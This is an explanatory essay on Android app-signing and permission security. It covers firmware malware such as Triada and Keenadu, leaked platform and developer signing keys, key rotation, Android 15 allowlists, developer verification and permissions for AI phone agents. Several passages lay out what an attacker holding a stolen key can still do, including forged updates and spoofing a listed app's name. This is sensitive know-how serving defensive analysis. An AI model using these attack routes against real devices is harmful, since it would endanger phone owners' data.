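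Malware on a system partition did not necessarily come from the factory. Gamba and colleagues found several known families there, mostly on cheap phones but also on some expensive ones. They warn that some of this malware could have exploited a flaw to install itself after sale. Studies of downloaded system images have a similar problem. DroidRay, a 2014 survey cited by Elsabagh and colleagues, found malware in 7.6% of 250 images, but the images came from forums and websites, and Sutter points out that someone may have altered such files.

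In 2017, criminals got a version of the Triada malware onto phones before the phones left the factory. Google confirmed this, as Schneier (2019) recounts in *Backdoor Built into Android Firmware*. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had described an earlier version in 2016. That version took control of phones by exploiting flaws in Android, then installed apps that sent spam and showed advertisements.

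Triada could alter Zygote, the process that starts every Android app. Code inside Zygote can enter each app as it starts and run under that app's user ID. If a messaging app has permission to read texts, the malware inside it can read them too, because Android's permission check doesn't distinguish between the two. The malware doesn't need to request a permission, so there is no request for an allowlist to block. Its presence in the system image also looked legitimate, because it was there when the phone left the factory. If the image was signed after the malware was added, the signature would have covered the malware too.

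Triada was still appearing in 2025. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2025) reports that Kaspersky detected more than 2,600 infections in Russia during two weeks of March, on counterfeits of popular phones. Shops may have sold them unknowingly. On a counterfeit phone, a matching platform key is even weaker evidence than usual that software is trustworthy, because whoever built the phone chose the key.

In February 2026 Kaspersky described Keenadu, a similar backdoor in the system images of Android tablets from several manufacturers, including the Chinese company Alldocube. According to Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers*, someone had added a malicious library to one of Android's core libraries while the system software was being built. Like Triada, Keenadu then got into Zygote and from there into every app.

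The signatures on these images were valid. CyberInsider's *New Keenadu Android backdoor found pre-installed in tablet firmware* reports that researchers therefore concluded the malware had been added during development, since the signatures should have failed if criminals had broken into an update server and swapped the files. Keenadu was also on the right partition, and the allowlist did not apply to it because it was part of Android's own code, not an app with a list entry.

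Kaspersky said the suppliers may not have known about the infection, InCyber reports in *Backdoor identified on Android tablets*. That explanation is weaker for the software versions Alldocube released after acknowledging a malware problem, which still contained the backdoor.

In February, Kaspersky reported more than 13,700 tablets infected with Keenadu, mainly in Russia, Japan and Germany. By late November, Keenadu had come preinstalled on more than 220,000 Android devices during 2026, according to *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Markovic, 2026). The increase may partly reflect better detection. Triada or Keenadu was on 88% of the infected devices.

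Malware can also take the form of an ordinary preinstalled app. In October 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a campaign it calls Midnight Mimosa, which affected cheap phones with MediaTek chips. *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) names Doogee and Cubot among the brands. Without the owner's approval, the malicious app could install and remove other apps, grant them permissions and run new code from the internet. Its main purpose seems to have been advertising fraud. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Bitdefender saw the app on thousands of devices in more than 150 countries over about two years, with the largest shares in Mexico, France and Italy.

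Midnight Mimosa was on the system partition, where the owner could not uninstall it. To do what it did, an app needs privileged permissions or the system's own user ID. Phones with Android 9 or later do not boot if an allowlist entry is missing, so on those phones whoever built the software image must have listed the app, signed it so that it did not need listing, or switched off the check. The rule relies on the builder, who can do any of the three.

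### The case for preinstallation

Phone makers have legitimate reasons to add apps. According to Gamba and colleagues, most do so to distinguish their products, usually through partnerships with mobile operators, social networks and other companies. The partners may pay for this, which could noticeably lower the price of a phone that sells for less than $100. Diallo and colleagues credit cheap phones with bringing more Africans online.

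A partner's payment can explain why a maker preinstalls its app, but it doesn't justify giving the app privileged permissions. The maker could install a social network's app in the ordinary app directory, let the owner remove it and have Android ask for access to contacts and location as usual. Samsung, Sony and LG were among the brands with Facebook's packages, so the practice is not limited to cheap phones.

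Makers can also object that counting permissions is unfair because some apps need many of them. The core "android" package does many jobs, and a support app may need to change settings. Gamba and colleagues agree that a long list of permissions does not by itself mean that an app violates anyone's privacy. But this defence applies only to permissions that an app uses. Most of the apps in the 2013 study had permissions they did not use, and an attacker who takes over such an app gets those too.

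Google's main safeguard is certification, which a phone brand must go through to include Google's apps unless a certified company designs the phone. Only 22% of the brands in the 2019 study were certified partners, although these included the largest brands. Uncertified brands might account for much of the malware, and many of the phones with Midnight Mimosa appear to be counterfeits or unbranded models. But Google does not publish the details of its tests, as Gamba et al. and Sutter both note, so outsiders cannot tell what certification would have caught.

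Certification has not kept careless code off well-known phones. Elsabagh and colleagues included the 20 largest makers in their sample, and more than three-quarters of all the images had a flaw. Nearly all the versions they examined predated Google's requirement for complete allowlists, so their results cannot show how much the lists helped. Google's Play Protect service also scans phones for harmful apps, but Midnight Mimosa could evade it.

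Even when researchers report a flaw, the phone's owner depends on the maker to fix it. Google and Motorola confirmed the leaks that Grace and colleagues reported in 2011, while HTC and Samsung were slow to reply or did not reply. Elsabagh and colleagues reported more than 370 flaws, and 147 had been entered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities by the time they published. Some makers never answered, and most wanted a working attack before they would act. By then only Android 7 to 9 still received security updates. People whose phones ran older versions could not expect a fix for a flawed system app, and they could not uninstall it.

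## Signing keys in the wrong hands, 2013 to 2026

Android grants signature permissions on the assumption that only a key's owner can produce a valid signature. Since 2013 that assumption has failed in three ways. Attackers have exploited flaws in the signature check, they have obtained keys that should have been secret, and device makers have signed software with keys that anyone could download.

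### Flaws in the signature check

The Master Key flaw of 2013 let an attacker change a signed app without invalidating its signature. Janus, a 2017 flaw, let an attacker add malicious code to an app while its signature stayed valid. By 2019, the Agent Smith malware was exploiting Janus to show fraudulent ads, according to Trend Micro's *Agent Smith Malware Infecting Android Apps, Devices for Adware*.

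Neither flaw exposed a signing key, so Google could fix both in Android's code. Meng and colleagues write that the signing mechanism has had no severe flaws since Android 9. A stolen key is harder to deal with, because a correctly working check still accepts the thief's signature.

### What a stolen key is worth

SmartTube is an ad-free YouTube player for Android TV with millions of installs and one maintainer, Yuriy Yuliskov. In late 2025 he announced that his signing key was no longer secret and that versions of the app contained malware. CyberInsider's *Popular YouTube app for Android TV SmartTube compromised with malware* reports that the app's built-in updater had delivered some of these versions. The malicious code collected details such as the device's model, network operator and local address, and sent data to a remote server. heise online's *Android TV* reports that the code could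 also receive instructions, but that early analyses found no sign that it had taken account data.

With a key like this, an attacker can replace the developer's apps on any device that has them. The forged version gets the real app's data and any access the user has already given it. If the developer has other apps with the same signature, the attacker can also use the signature permissions those apps define. But the key doesn't grant the operating system's own signature permissions, and on a device without the developer's apps, it only allows the attacker to give a new app a familiar signature.

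The attacker also has to get the forged version onto the device, and SmartTube's updater made that easy. Accounts differ on how much the stolen key mattered. Yuliskov said an unknown person had access to it, while Android Authority reports that malware had infected the computer that built the official releases. If so, Yuliskov may have signed some infected versions himself, and keeping the key in secure hardware would not have prevented that. Google's developer verification would not have helped either. TechSpot's *SmartTube has been compromised* points out that identity checks do not stop an update signed with a stolen key.

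The signing key to a privileged app is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary app's key. A forged update replaces the preinstalled app and keeps its privileged permissions, though it cannot gain new ones. This works only on phones that came with the app, because a new app with the same signature gets none of those permissions.

Meng and colleagues found one of Baidu's signing keys in a public code repository, along with its password. Four apps signed with that key came preinstalled on phones from five makers. Three of the apps, including a keyboard and a location service, were in priv-app directories on Samsung, Vivo or Honor phones. All four request the phone's hardware identifiers and the list of installed apps, which Android 10 and 11 stopped ordinary apps from reading. Samsung's customers therefore depended on how Baidu handled this key, however well Samsung guarded its own.

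An attacker with the platform key can sign a new app that gets the system's signature permissions or user ID without prompting the phone's owner. Until Android 15, such an app did not need an allowlist entry either. The attacker can also forge updates to the maker's own platform-signed apps.

An attacker with a phone maker's platform key must still get a malicious app onto one of that maker's phones, and cannot use the key to replace the whole operating system, because system updates have a separate key (Rapid7, *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users*, 2022).

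### The platform certificates of 2022

On November 11, 2022, Łukasz Siewierski of Google's Android security team filed a report titled "Platform certificates used to sign malware". Google published it on November 30 through its Android Partner Vulnerability Initiative, which handles security problems in device makers' versions of Android. The report listed ten platform certificates and malware samples with matching signatures. The danger was that someone had used the private keys behind the certificates. News reports described the certificates themselves as leaked, but certificates are public.

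Google's report did not name the companies. Journalists and other researchers identified some of them by looking up the samples on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files and shows details of their signatures. 9to5Google lists Samsung, LG, the chip company MediaTek, Revoview, and szroco, which makes the Onn tablets sold by Walmart. The owners of some of the ten keys remained unidentified.

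VirusTotal had first scanned some of the samples, including one with Samsung's signature, in 2016, so someone outside Samsung may have been able to sign apps as Samsung for at least six years before the public heard about it.

Rapid7 found that the samples were adware, which makes money by showing advertisements. It had expected a key this powerful to be held by a sophisticated group, perhaps one working for a government, and such groups usually try to stay hidden. It concluded that the keys may have been widely available. One sample's package name, given as com.metasploit.stage in bestgamerst's copy of XDA's news report, fits that explanation because Metasploit is a free toolkit that both security testers and criminals use.

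Nobody has publicly explained how the keys leaked. Cimpanu (2022), in *Samsung, MediaTek, and other Android platform certs were leaked*, mentions a break-in at the companies and a malicious employee as possibilities. In IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones* (2023), Rapid7's Erick Galinkin said there was no way to know whether only ten keys had leaked. Google could list these ten because malware signed with them had been found. An attacker who used another key against only a few targets might never have left a sample for anyone to find.

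Google said that its partners "promptly implemented mitigation measures" once it told them about the problem. It also said that Play Protect and a test that scans system images could detect the malware, and that there was no indication the malware had been on Google Play. According to 9to5Google, the problem first became known in May 2022, six months before Siewierski filed the report. According to Google's report, all affected parties knew of the findings, but flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised* asked whether that included the phones' owners.

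Samsung said it had issued security patches since 2016, "upon being made aware of the issue", and knew of no related security incidents. By its own account, Samsung had known about the issue for six years. It did not explain what the patches did.

Neither company said whether Samsung's phones would stop trusting the old key. Cimpanu reports that Google worked with the makers to revoke and replace the certificates, but Samsung was still using its old one. Schneier (2022), in *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware*, quotes a news report that found 101 pages of results for the compromised key on an app archive. The results included Samsung Pay, Samsung Account, the Bixby assistant and the phone app, and some of the updates were from the day of the search. Samsung's patches may have blocked the known malware another way, but that would not stop a new app signed with the same key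 unless the patches also limited the access the signature gave.

There is little public evidence of how much harm the keys did. Google's statement covers only apps in its store, and the samples must have been circulating somewhere for people to submit them to VirusTotal. The "millions" in the title of Android Central's *Leaked Android certificates left millions of smartphones vulnerable to malware* are phones that were exposed, and far fewer may have been infected.

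### Why a leaked key is hard to withdraw

If someone steals a website's key, a certificate authority can revoke the site's certificate. No outside authority can do this for Android developers, who sign their own certificates. They cannot simply switch to a new key either, because a phone would reject an update whose signature doesn't match the installed app's, even from the same developer.

Yuliskov got around this by releasing SmartTube with a new key and a new package name. Devices treated it as a different app and installed it alongside the old one, which stopped receiving updates and had to be removed by the user. Google Play Protect had meanwhile begun disabling the old version, which had some of the effect of a revocation. But this protection depends on Google noticing the problem, and it does not cover devices without Google's services.

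Since Android 9, a developer has been able to keep the same app and change its key, a process called key rotation. It works like this, according to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*:

1. The developer creates a new key and uses the old one to sign the new key's certificate.
2. The next update contains both certificates and is signed with the new key.
3. The phone recognises the old certificate, checks that the old key approved the new one, and accepts the update.
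4. If the developer changes keys again, the next update adds another certificate to the chain.

The update also specifies what the old key can still do. A developer might let other apps signed with the old key keep using a signature permission that the updated app defines, so that a company with several linked apps does not have to update them all at once. After a leak, however, the thief's apps can also keep using that permission.

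A second option, called rollback, lets the old key sign updates again. Before Android 12, a phone could return to an app's previous version just after a key change only if this option was on. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1* says that turning it on "defeats the purpose of rotation".

Even with both options off, rotation cannot fully undo a theft. The chain proves only that someone with the old key approved the new one, and the thief has the old key too. A phone that has not yet installed the developer's update with the new key cannot distinguish the developer's approval from the thief's. Rotation therefore protects users best if the developer does it before a leak, or if the developer's update reaches them before a forged one.

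Older phones are another problem. By default, only phones with Android 13 or later switch to the new key. A developer can extend the change back to Android 9, but earlier versions ignore key rotation. As long as the developer supports those versions, each release must still carry a signature from the leaked key, and phones running them will accept a forged update with that signature.

Early faults made key rotation less attractive to companies with linked apps. Suppose the company behind the notes and reminders apps replaced their shared key with a new key for each, which is good practice because a later leak would expose only one app. Before Android 12, this would have cut off the reminders app's access to the notes, because the system did not recognise that both new keys had replaced the same old one. A separate fault, fixed in Android 11, could drop part of the signing history of apps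 that shared a user ID.

Android 17 added a signature scheme that pairs a conventional key with one designed to resist quantum computers, and phones treat the move to this pair as a key rotation. The scheme protects against someone who calculates a private key from its public certificate, but does much less against someone who copies both keys from the developer's computer. Apps still need a signature from a single conventional key for older phones. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* suggests leaving rollback on for that key at first, in case the new signatures cause trouble, and removing it later. This is sensible if the key is still secret, but would be a mistake if it has leaked.

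Replacing a platform key is harder than replacing an ordinary one because so much software depends on it. If Samsung changes the key for the "android" package, it has to either re-sign each of its platform-signed apps or have the system keep accepting the old key. Accepting the old key keeps the phone working, but it also leaves the thief's apps eligible for signature permissions. Samsung would have to coordinate the change across apps that it updates separately from the system, and phones that no longer receive system updates would still trust the old key.

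This may explain why Samsung kept using it, though not why the problem remained after six years. Google's report advised makers to sign fewer apps with the platform key, which would "significantly lower the cost of rotating platform keys" after another leak. Doing so would also leave fewer apps for an attacker to imitate. An assistant or payment app may need some of the system's permissions, but a maker could sign such apps with other keys and list the permissions each one needs.

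### Keys that were public from the start

Android's public source code includes test keys that anyone can download and use to sign software, and some makers sell devices without replacing them. *On Almost Signing Android Builds* (Visinescu, 2024) reports that consultants at the security company NCC Group sometimes find system software signed with publicly known private keys. This leaves a device vulnerable even if it has secure boot, which checks at startup that the operating system carries an approved signature. NCC Group released a script that checks system software for such keys.

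In January 2024, Meta's security testing team, Red Team X, disclosed that Android device makers had signed APEX packages with test keys. Android uses these packages to update parts of the operating system without replacing all of it. Because the test keys were publicly available, an attacker could sign a replacement package that the phone would accept as genuine. An APEX package can contain code that runs inside the system, so the attacker might not need an app with special permissions.

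The official record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2023-45779*, classes it as a local escalation of privilege, meaning that an attacker who can already run code on the phone, for example through a malicious app, can use it to gain greater privileges. The attack requires no action from the user. Fairphone, a Dutch phone maker, announced a fix on the day Meta's team published its findings.

The cause here was a mistake by the makers, not theft. They had built their software from Google's code and failed to replace a file meant only for testing. Phones accept a test key just as they accept any other.

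### Keys in public code

Developers also publish their own keys by accident. From April 2023 to August 2024, Meng and colleagues searched GitHub every month for Android projects that contained a keystore, a password-protected file that holds signing keys. They collected 56,510 of these files. In 82.5% of cases, the project also contained the password in plain text, often in the app's build settings.

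Many of the files were duplicates. Removing them left 5,673 keystores that anyone could open, containing 6,602 signing keys. The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456". The researchers did not try to guess any passwords, and they searched only GitHub, and only for two types of file, so there are probably more exposed keys than they found.

A key from an abandoned student project does little harm, so the researchers looked for the keys that mattered by comparing them with the signatures on 4,196 apps. These included about 2,000 popular free apps from Google Play and the Chinese store Wandoujia, and the software preinstalled on 11 devices. They report that 26 certificates matched and had signed 278 apps, of which 26 came from app stores and 252 were preinstalled.

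The store apps are the paper's strongest evidence. They make up just over 1% of the popular apps in the sample, and their developers include large companies such as Baidu, the travel company Ctrip and the video company Kwai. Evidently, experienced developers also publish keys by accident. The researchers also showed on a real device that a forged version of one of these apps could replace the genuine one.

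The figure for preinstalled apps is less alarming than it looks, because twelve of the thirteen keys involved are test keys from Android's public source code. The thirteenth is Baidu's. The paper therefore shows that makers, including Google with its Pixel phones, had shipped some components with test signatures, not that seven manufacturers had lost their secret keys.

Ten of the twelve test keys had signed only one component each, such as a package of Wi-Fi settings and text. Anyone can forge that component's signature, but this is not the same as having the platform key. Meng and colleagues correctly warn that any app signed with a platform certificate can inherit the system's permissions, but they do not show that any of the twelve is a device's platform key. They also suggest, without testing it, that a forged update to a privileged app could stop a phone from booting. This seems doubtful,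 because Android's boot check ignores updated copies of preinstalled apps.

The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. It gives 252 as both the number of preinstalled apps with compromised keys and the number of core system apps that different makers had signed with different keys. These are separate groups, so one figure may have been copied from the other by mistake. The paper's lists name only 24 different preinstalled apps with compromised keys, or 50 if an app is counted once for each brand. A further 27 copies belong to a compatibility test that the paper mentions separately. The paper identifies only 21 of the 26 certificates individually, and attributes one of them to Xiaomi in one list and to Android's public code in another.

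The claim that the leaks affect "over 10 billion users" cannot be right, since that is more than the world's population. The figure is a total of installs, so it counts a person more than once if they install several of the apps, or the same app on several phones. Huawei's store alone reports 26.7 billion installs of Baidu's search app. The number of people affected could still be very large, but the paper gives no way to estimate it.

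One of the exposed keys belongs to CarLife+, a Baidu app that connects phones to car displays. More than 1,100 vehicle models from 99 manufacturers support it. Meng and colleagues argue that a forged version could monitor what drivers do or fill the car's screen with advertisements. But the key they matched signs the phone app, so an attacker would first have to replace the app on the driver's phone. The researchers did not try the attack on a car.

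They told the affected developers and waited at least 90 days before publishing details. The repositories are no longer public, but anyone who had already copied a key still has it. Some developers acknowledged the warning, but at the time of writing, only one of those with apps in the stores had finished replacing its key.

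## Narrower grants, 2019 to 2026: signer lists, roles and added consent

For years, a certificate match was enough to get almost any signature permission, which is why a stolen platform key is so useful. Since Android 10 (2019), Google has added conditions to some of these grants, such as the user's agreement or an entry in a list. It has also given companies ways to trust a partner's app without signing it with their own key.

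### Asking before an app reads the screen

Privileged apps could once take screenshots silently. According to the Android Open Source Project, since Android 10 an app needs both a signature permission and the user's consent to read what is on the screen. Privileged apps that relied on silent capture can use MediaProjection instead, the interface through which ordinary apps ask to record the screen.

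Requiring consent for screen capture is sensible because the screen shows the contents of every other app. An app that can capture it can read messages and bank balances without breaking into the apps that hold them. Most people can also understand a request to capture the screen, unlike a request to configure network interfaces.

The prompt makes it harder for a company to collect this data secretly through a preinstalled app. It also gives some protection against a confused deputy attack, in which a store app tricks a careless privileged app into capturing the screen, because the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse it. The prompt does little against malware like Triada, which runs inside each app and can read its contents.

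Android 10, by contrast, stopped letting store apps read permanent hardware identifiers with only the user's consent. An app now needs an allowlisted privileged permission to read them. This made it harder for store apps to track phones, but a preinstalled app can still read the identifiers if the device maker allowlists it.

### Permissions that come with a job

Android 10 also introduced roles. A role is a named job, such as browser, dialler or text messaging app, with permissions attached. For jobs like these, one app holds the role at a time, and the user can choose which app.

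An app must be able to perform a role's functions to qualify for it. For the SMS role, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android roles*, it must be able to send messages, receive incoming texts and picture messages, and send the quick replies people choose when they decline a call. This requirement addresses a problem researchers repeatedly found in system images, where apps had permissions unrelated to their purpose.

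Some roles do not depend on where the app came from. For example, any app can qualify as the assistant if it can respond to a request for help using context such as which app is open, or if it runs a suitable always-on voice service. However, assistants that come with the phone often have further permissions.

Most roles whose names begin with SYSTEM_ are open only to apps in the system image, and only the device maker can grant them. The apps must also meet other conditions. For example, an app that predicts which app the user will open next must not have permission to use the internet. It has to go online through interfaces whose code is public, and it can connect directly to only a few system apps. It may share data with other apps only if the user takes a direct action, such as pressing a button, each time. Similar conditions apply to apps that process notifications, camera images or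 the sound around the phone.

These conditions limit data collection more directly than an allowlist does, because they cover what happens to the data after an app has read it. But they apply only to apps in these roles, so a maker can still give another preinstalled app individual permissions to collect similar data. Some of the conditions are also hard to test. A program can check whether an app has a component for receiving texts, but cannot easily check that parental control is the "sole purpose" of an app with the supervision role.

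### Naming an outside company's certificate

If a phone maker signs a partner's app with the platform key to give it one of the system's signature permissions, the app becomes eligible for all the others too. Android 12 added a narrower option, the knownSigner flag. Whoever defines a signature permission can now list hashes of outside certificates, and the system grants the permission to apps signed with a matching certificate, according to Android Developers' *Define a custom app permission*. The partner keeps its own key, and its app can be added after the phone has gone on sale.

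Code published by the e Foundation, which develops the Android version /e/OS, shows that Google's engineers added the flag to a permission for changing Wi-Fi settings. The list of trusted certificates for that permission is empty by default, so no app can get the permission through the flag until someone adds a certificate.

If the partner's key leaks, the thief gets only the permissions that list the partner's certificate, which is far less than the platform key would give. But the flag does not check the app's name, so any app the thief signs with that key qualifies.

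According to the commit that introduced the flag, an app qualifies if its current signer or any previous one is on the list, so a partner can change keys without losing access. But a stolen key keeps working, even after the partner replaces it, until someone removes its certificate from the list. For one of the system's own permissions, that would usually take a system update.

Mobile operators have had a similar arrangement, called carrier privileges, since Android 5.1. An operator stores a hash of its app's certificate on the SIM card. The phone compares this with the app's signature and, if they match, lets the app use functions meant for operators. The operator can distribute the app through Google Play without having a phone maker preinstall it or sign it with the platform key. The card can also specify the app's package name, but if it doesn't, any app signed with that certificate qualifies.

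The app can read the phone's hardware number and the subscriber's identity, filter incoming texts, create texts that appear to have just arrived, and send texts without saving them in the phone's message store. The Android Open Source Project confirms that operators have access to all incoming texts. The operator's network carries those texts anyway, so the app gives the company little information it couldn't already get. A thief with the operator's signing key would gain much more, including any login codes that arrive by text.

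Still, carrier privileges are easier to withdraw than trust in a platform key. The operator can update the certificates on the card over the network, and the app loses its privileges when the user removes the SIM. Google also limits them to functions related to mobile service. Device makers cannot disable any of these functions, and users have little say beyond choosing an operator.

### Android 15's list for platform-signed apps

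Android 15, released in 2024, narrowed the signature rule itself by introducing an allowlist for platform-signed apps that are not in the system image. The list covers platform signature permissions, which are the signature permissions that the "android" package defines. According to the Android Open Source Project, if the device maker has not listed such an app for one of these permissions, the system treats the request as if the app were not platform-signed.

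The code in Zhang's *Add signature permission allowlist* handles a request for a signature permission like this:

1. The system compares the app's certificate with those of the app that defined the permission and of the "android" package. If neither matches, the app does not qualify by signature.
2. If an app other than "android" defined the permission, a match is still enough.
3. If "android" defined it and the requesting app is in the system image, a match is also enough. After an update, this holds only for permissions that the original version requested.
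4. Otherwise, the system looks for an entry with the app's name and the permission. If there is none, it logs a warning and rejects the match.

The last step has an exception for debuggable builds, versions of Android that engineers use for testing. On those, the system logs the warning but still accepts the match. Phones on sale normally run a build without this exception.

In the earlier example of four apps, the user-installed repair tool got INSTALL_PACKAGES on every version before Android 15 because it was signed with the platform key. On Android 15, the user can still install the tool, but it doesn't get the permission unless the maker lists it by name. If the maker put the same tool in the ordinary app directory of the system image, it would get the permission without being on any list. The new rule therefore doesn't limit a maker that signs a bundled app containing an advertising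 company's code.

A companion rule covers shared user IDs. Before Android 15, a platform-signed app from any source could ask to run under the system's own user ID. Now a platform-signed app from outside the system image can't be installed if it tries to join a user ID shared by platform-signed apps, unless the phone's maker has put it on an allowlist, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist*.

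Together, the two rules change what a thief can do with a stolen platform key:

| What the thief tries | Android 14 | Android 15 |
|---|---|---|
| New app requests a platform signature permission | Granted | Refused unless listed |
| New app joins the system's user ID | Allowed | Cannot be installed unless listed |
| New app requests a signature permission that another app defined | Granted | Granted |
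| Forged update uses a preinstalled app's existing signature permissions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forged update requests a further platform signature permission | Granted | Refused unless listed |

The thief can no longer use the easiest attack, which was to sign a new app under any name and receive the system's permissions. Forged updates are the largest remaining danger. In 2022, Samsung's phone app and Bixby assistant were signed with the compromised key, and a forged version of either could still inherit the original's permissions. The new list does not reduce this risk, but signing fewer apps with the platform key would, as Google advised that year.

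A thief with the platform key can also exploit the list. The system identifies a listed app by its name and signature, and developers choose their apps' names. If the maker has listed the repair tool, the thief can give a malicious app the tool's name and get INSTALL_PACKAGES, even on phones that never had the tool. The new rule also doesn't protect the bank from the earlier example, because a platform-signed app can still get the signature permission that the bank defined for its own two apps.

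Neither Google's documentation nor the commits mention the 2022 leak, so the public record does not show that it led Google to make this change. It may have been a reason, since the list blocks one of the main uses of a leaked platform key. The reason given in the documentation is that device makers previously had "little control" over which of these permissions such apps could get. Zhang's commit and the one for shared user IDs, Buynytskyy's *Allowlist for platform signed package/sharedUid-s*, cite the same internal bug report but do not describe what is in it.

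The change also affected legitimate software. 42Gears sells programs for managing employees' devices, which rely on helper apps with device makers' platform signatures. On Android 15, the helpers lose important permissions unless each maker adds them to its list. 42Gears compared possible replacements for the affected features on devices from Lenovo, Zebra, Honeywell, Bluebird and Datalogic. Zebra offered replacements for most of them, including remote unlocking. Two features had no replacement on any of the five brands: setting default apps and shutting down apps the employer does not allow.

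42Gears advised affected customers to postpone Android 15 until the makers had listed its helpers, so a rule meant to limit powerful apps gave some companies a reason to delay a system upgrade. Makers had been putting their most powerful signature on outside companies' apps. This often seems to have been unnecessary, since many of the replacements work through the maker's own configuration tools, which can offer a particular setting without a platform-signed app. Customers who had enrolled their devices as fully managed by the employer lost little.

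### Google Play as an ordinary app

On most phones, Google's own apps are among the privileged ones. Google Play services provides other apps with functions such as location and notifications, and the operating system may also rely on it. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, does not include Google Play, but the owner can install it as an ordinary app with "absolutely no special access or privileges", according to GrapheneOS's *Usage guide*.

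This works through a compatibility layer, code that lets Google Play run within the limits of an ordinary app. Where Play services is written to use privileged access, the layer can often make it use the method available to any other app. By default, GrapheneOS redirects requests for Google's location service to its own replacement. The Play Store can install apps, but the owner has to authorise it as a source and agree to each installation. The owner can also confine Google Play to a separate profile, so that apps in other profiles cannot use it.

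The project argues that in many cases Play services doesn't need the privileged access it expects. This challenges one of the main reasons for not asking the user, that system apps need deep integration and refusing them a permission would break the phone. The evidence is the developers' own account, but the system works, and they describe its Google Play support as close to fully functional.

Features that need the operating system itself to use Play services as a provider are unavailable on GrapheneOS. Push notifications may not work properly unless the owner exempts Play services from battery restrictions. Managing eSIMs (built-in SIM cards) requires proprietary Google code that stays off until the owner enables it.

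Banking apps are a particular problem because many of them check whether Google has certified the phone's operating system, and GrapheneOS is not certified. No permission can fix this, since the check concerns the origin of the operating system.

Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's display, does need privileged access. GrapheneOS gives it none by default. The owner turns on separate settings for wired or wireless connections, after reading a message that explains what access each one gives. A wired connection needs far less access than a wireless one. On an ordinary Android phone, the manufacturer makes these decisions in an allowlist. GrapheneOS shows that a system can let users decide on at least some privileged access in terms they understand. However, its users may be unusually willing to read such messages, and its developers have to extend the compatibility layer case by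 case.

### A checked identity for developers

All these rules govern what an app may do once it is on the phone. Google's developer verification, described earlier, governs how apps get installed and should make it harder for people who release malware to return under another name.

The first stage was narrower than Google had planned. The Android Developers Blog (2025) announced that from September 2026, any app installed on a certified device in the first four countries would have to come from a verified developer. When the rule took effect, it covered only apps installed from seven stores: Google Play and those of Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi (Android Developers). Pogorelec reports that the worldwide expansion will also cover these stores before websites and open-source catalogues.

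According to Bonggolto's *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* (2026), people who want an unregistered app will have to go through what Google calls the advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait. Google announced this route in March 2026 after hearing from experienced users who wanted to take the risk themselves. The process is also meant to protect people from scams. A caller posing as a bank employee may talk someone past a warning, but will find it harder to keep up the pressure for a whole day. Apps that an employer distributes through its own store to managed devices are exempt because Google assumes that the employer's administrators have vetted them, according to its *Understanding Android developer verification*.

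Google's main evidence is its finding, reported in It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*, that apps from internet sources are over 50 times more likely to contain malware than apps from Google Play. This supports the view that installing apps from the open internet is risky, but it doesn't show how much of the difference identity checks would remove, because Google Play also scans apps and enforces other rules. A criminal might also register with a stolen identity or pay someone else to register.

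Verification would make little difference to a thief with a platform key. A new malicious app would need its own registration, but Android 15 already denies such an app the system's permissions unless the maker has listed it. A forged update would pass verification because it would have the name and certificate that the real developer had registered.

The best-known critic is F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps. It argues that people should be able to run whatever programs they want on computers they own, and it has asked regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere to investigate Google's plan as a threat to competition, Android Authority reports. Google replies that developers can still use any store or offer their apps directly. That is true of developers who register, but the rest will depend on users willing to wait a day.

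Other critics worry about the identity records, because some developers have good reason to stay anonymous, such as those whose apps help people avoid censorship. Gadget Hacks points out that registration links a legal identity to a specific app, and that a court could demand the record or someone could leak it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that such a gate encourages authorities to "block things they don't like".

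This objection is stronger than the complaint about inconvenience, because neither the advanced flow nor a short registration form resolves it. Accounts for students and hobbyists require no government ID, but their 50-device limit makes them of little use to someone who wants to reach the public. Registered apps account for over 99% of installs, but that doesn't resolve the objection either, because the developers with the most to fear may be among those whose apps make up the rest.

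The rule does not apply to uncertified systems such as GrapheneOS, so developers who refuse to register can still reach people who use them. But certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

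## Phone assistants with system permissions, 2024 to 2026

To book a ride or order a meal, a phone assistant has to act inside another company's app. Android's sandbox normally prevents this, but Google has made two exceptions for AI agents. With AppFunctions, an app publishes a list of actions that an agent can call. With Computer Control, the agent looks at the app's screen and taps it as a person would. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that app developers are "fully in control" of AppFunctions, while the assistant that came with the phone "is in control" of Computer Control.

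Android uses provenance to decide which agents qualify for AppFunctions and for Computer Control. The user also has a say, but much less of one for AppFunctions.

### Calling a function in another app

Suppose a notes app lets agents create notes. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, it works like this:

1. The developer marks the function in the app's code and describes in plain language what it does and what information it needs.
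2. A Google library turns this into an XML file, which Android uses to index the functions available on the phone.
3. The agent searches the index, chooses a function that fits the user's request and fills in the details.
4. Android passes the request to the notes app, which creates the note and returns the result.

Google compares these functions to the tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. MCP tools usually run on a server, while AppFunctions run on the phone and can use whatever data the app has there. A single request can involve several apps. In one of Google's examples, the agent finds a recipe in an email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list in another app.

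Two permissions protect the exchange. Like an autofill service, the notes app must protect its functions with a signature permission that only the system holds, here BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE. The agent therefore has to call them through the system, which requires EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. An app doesn't need this permission to call its own functions.

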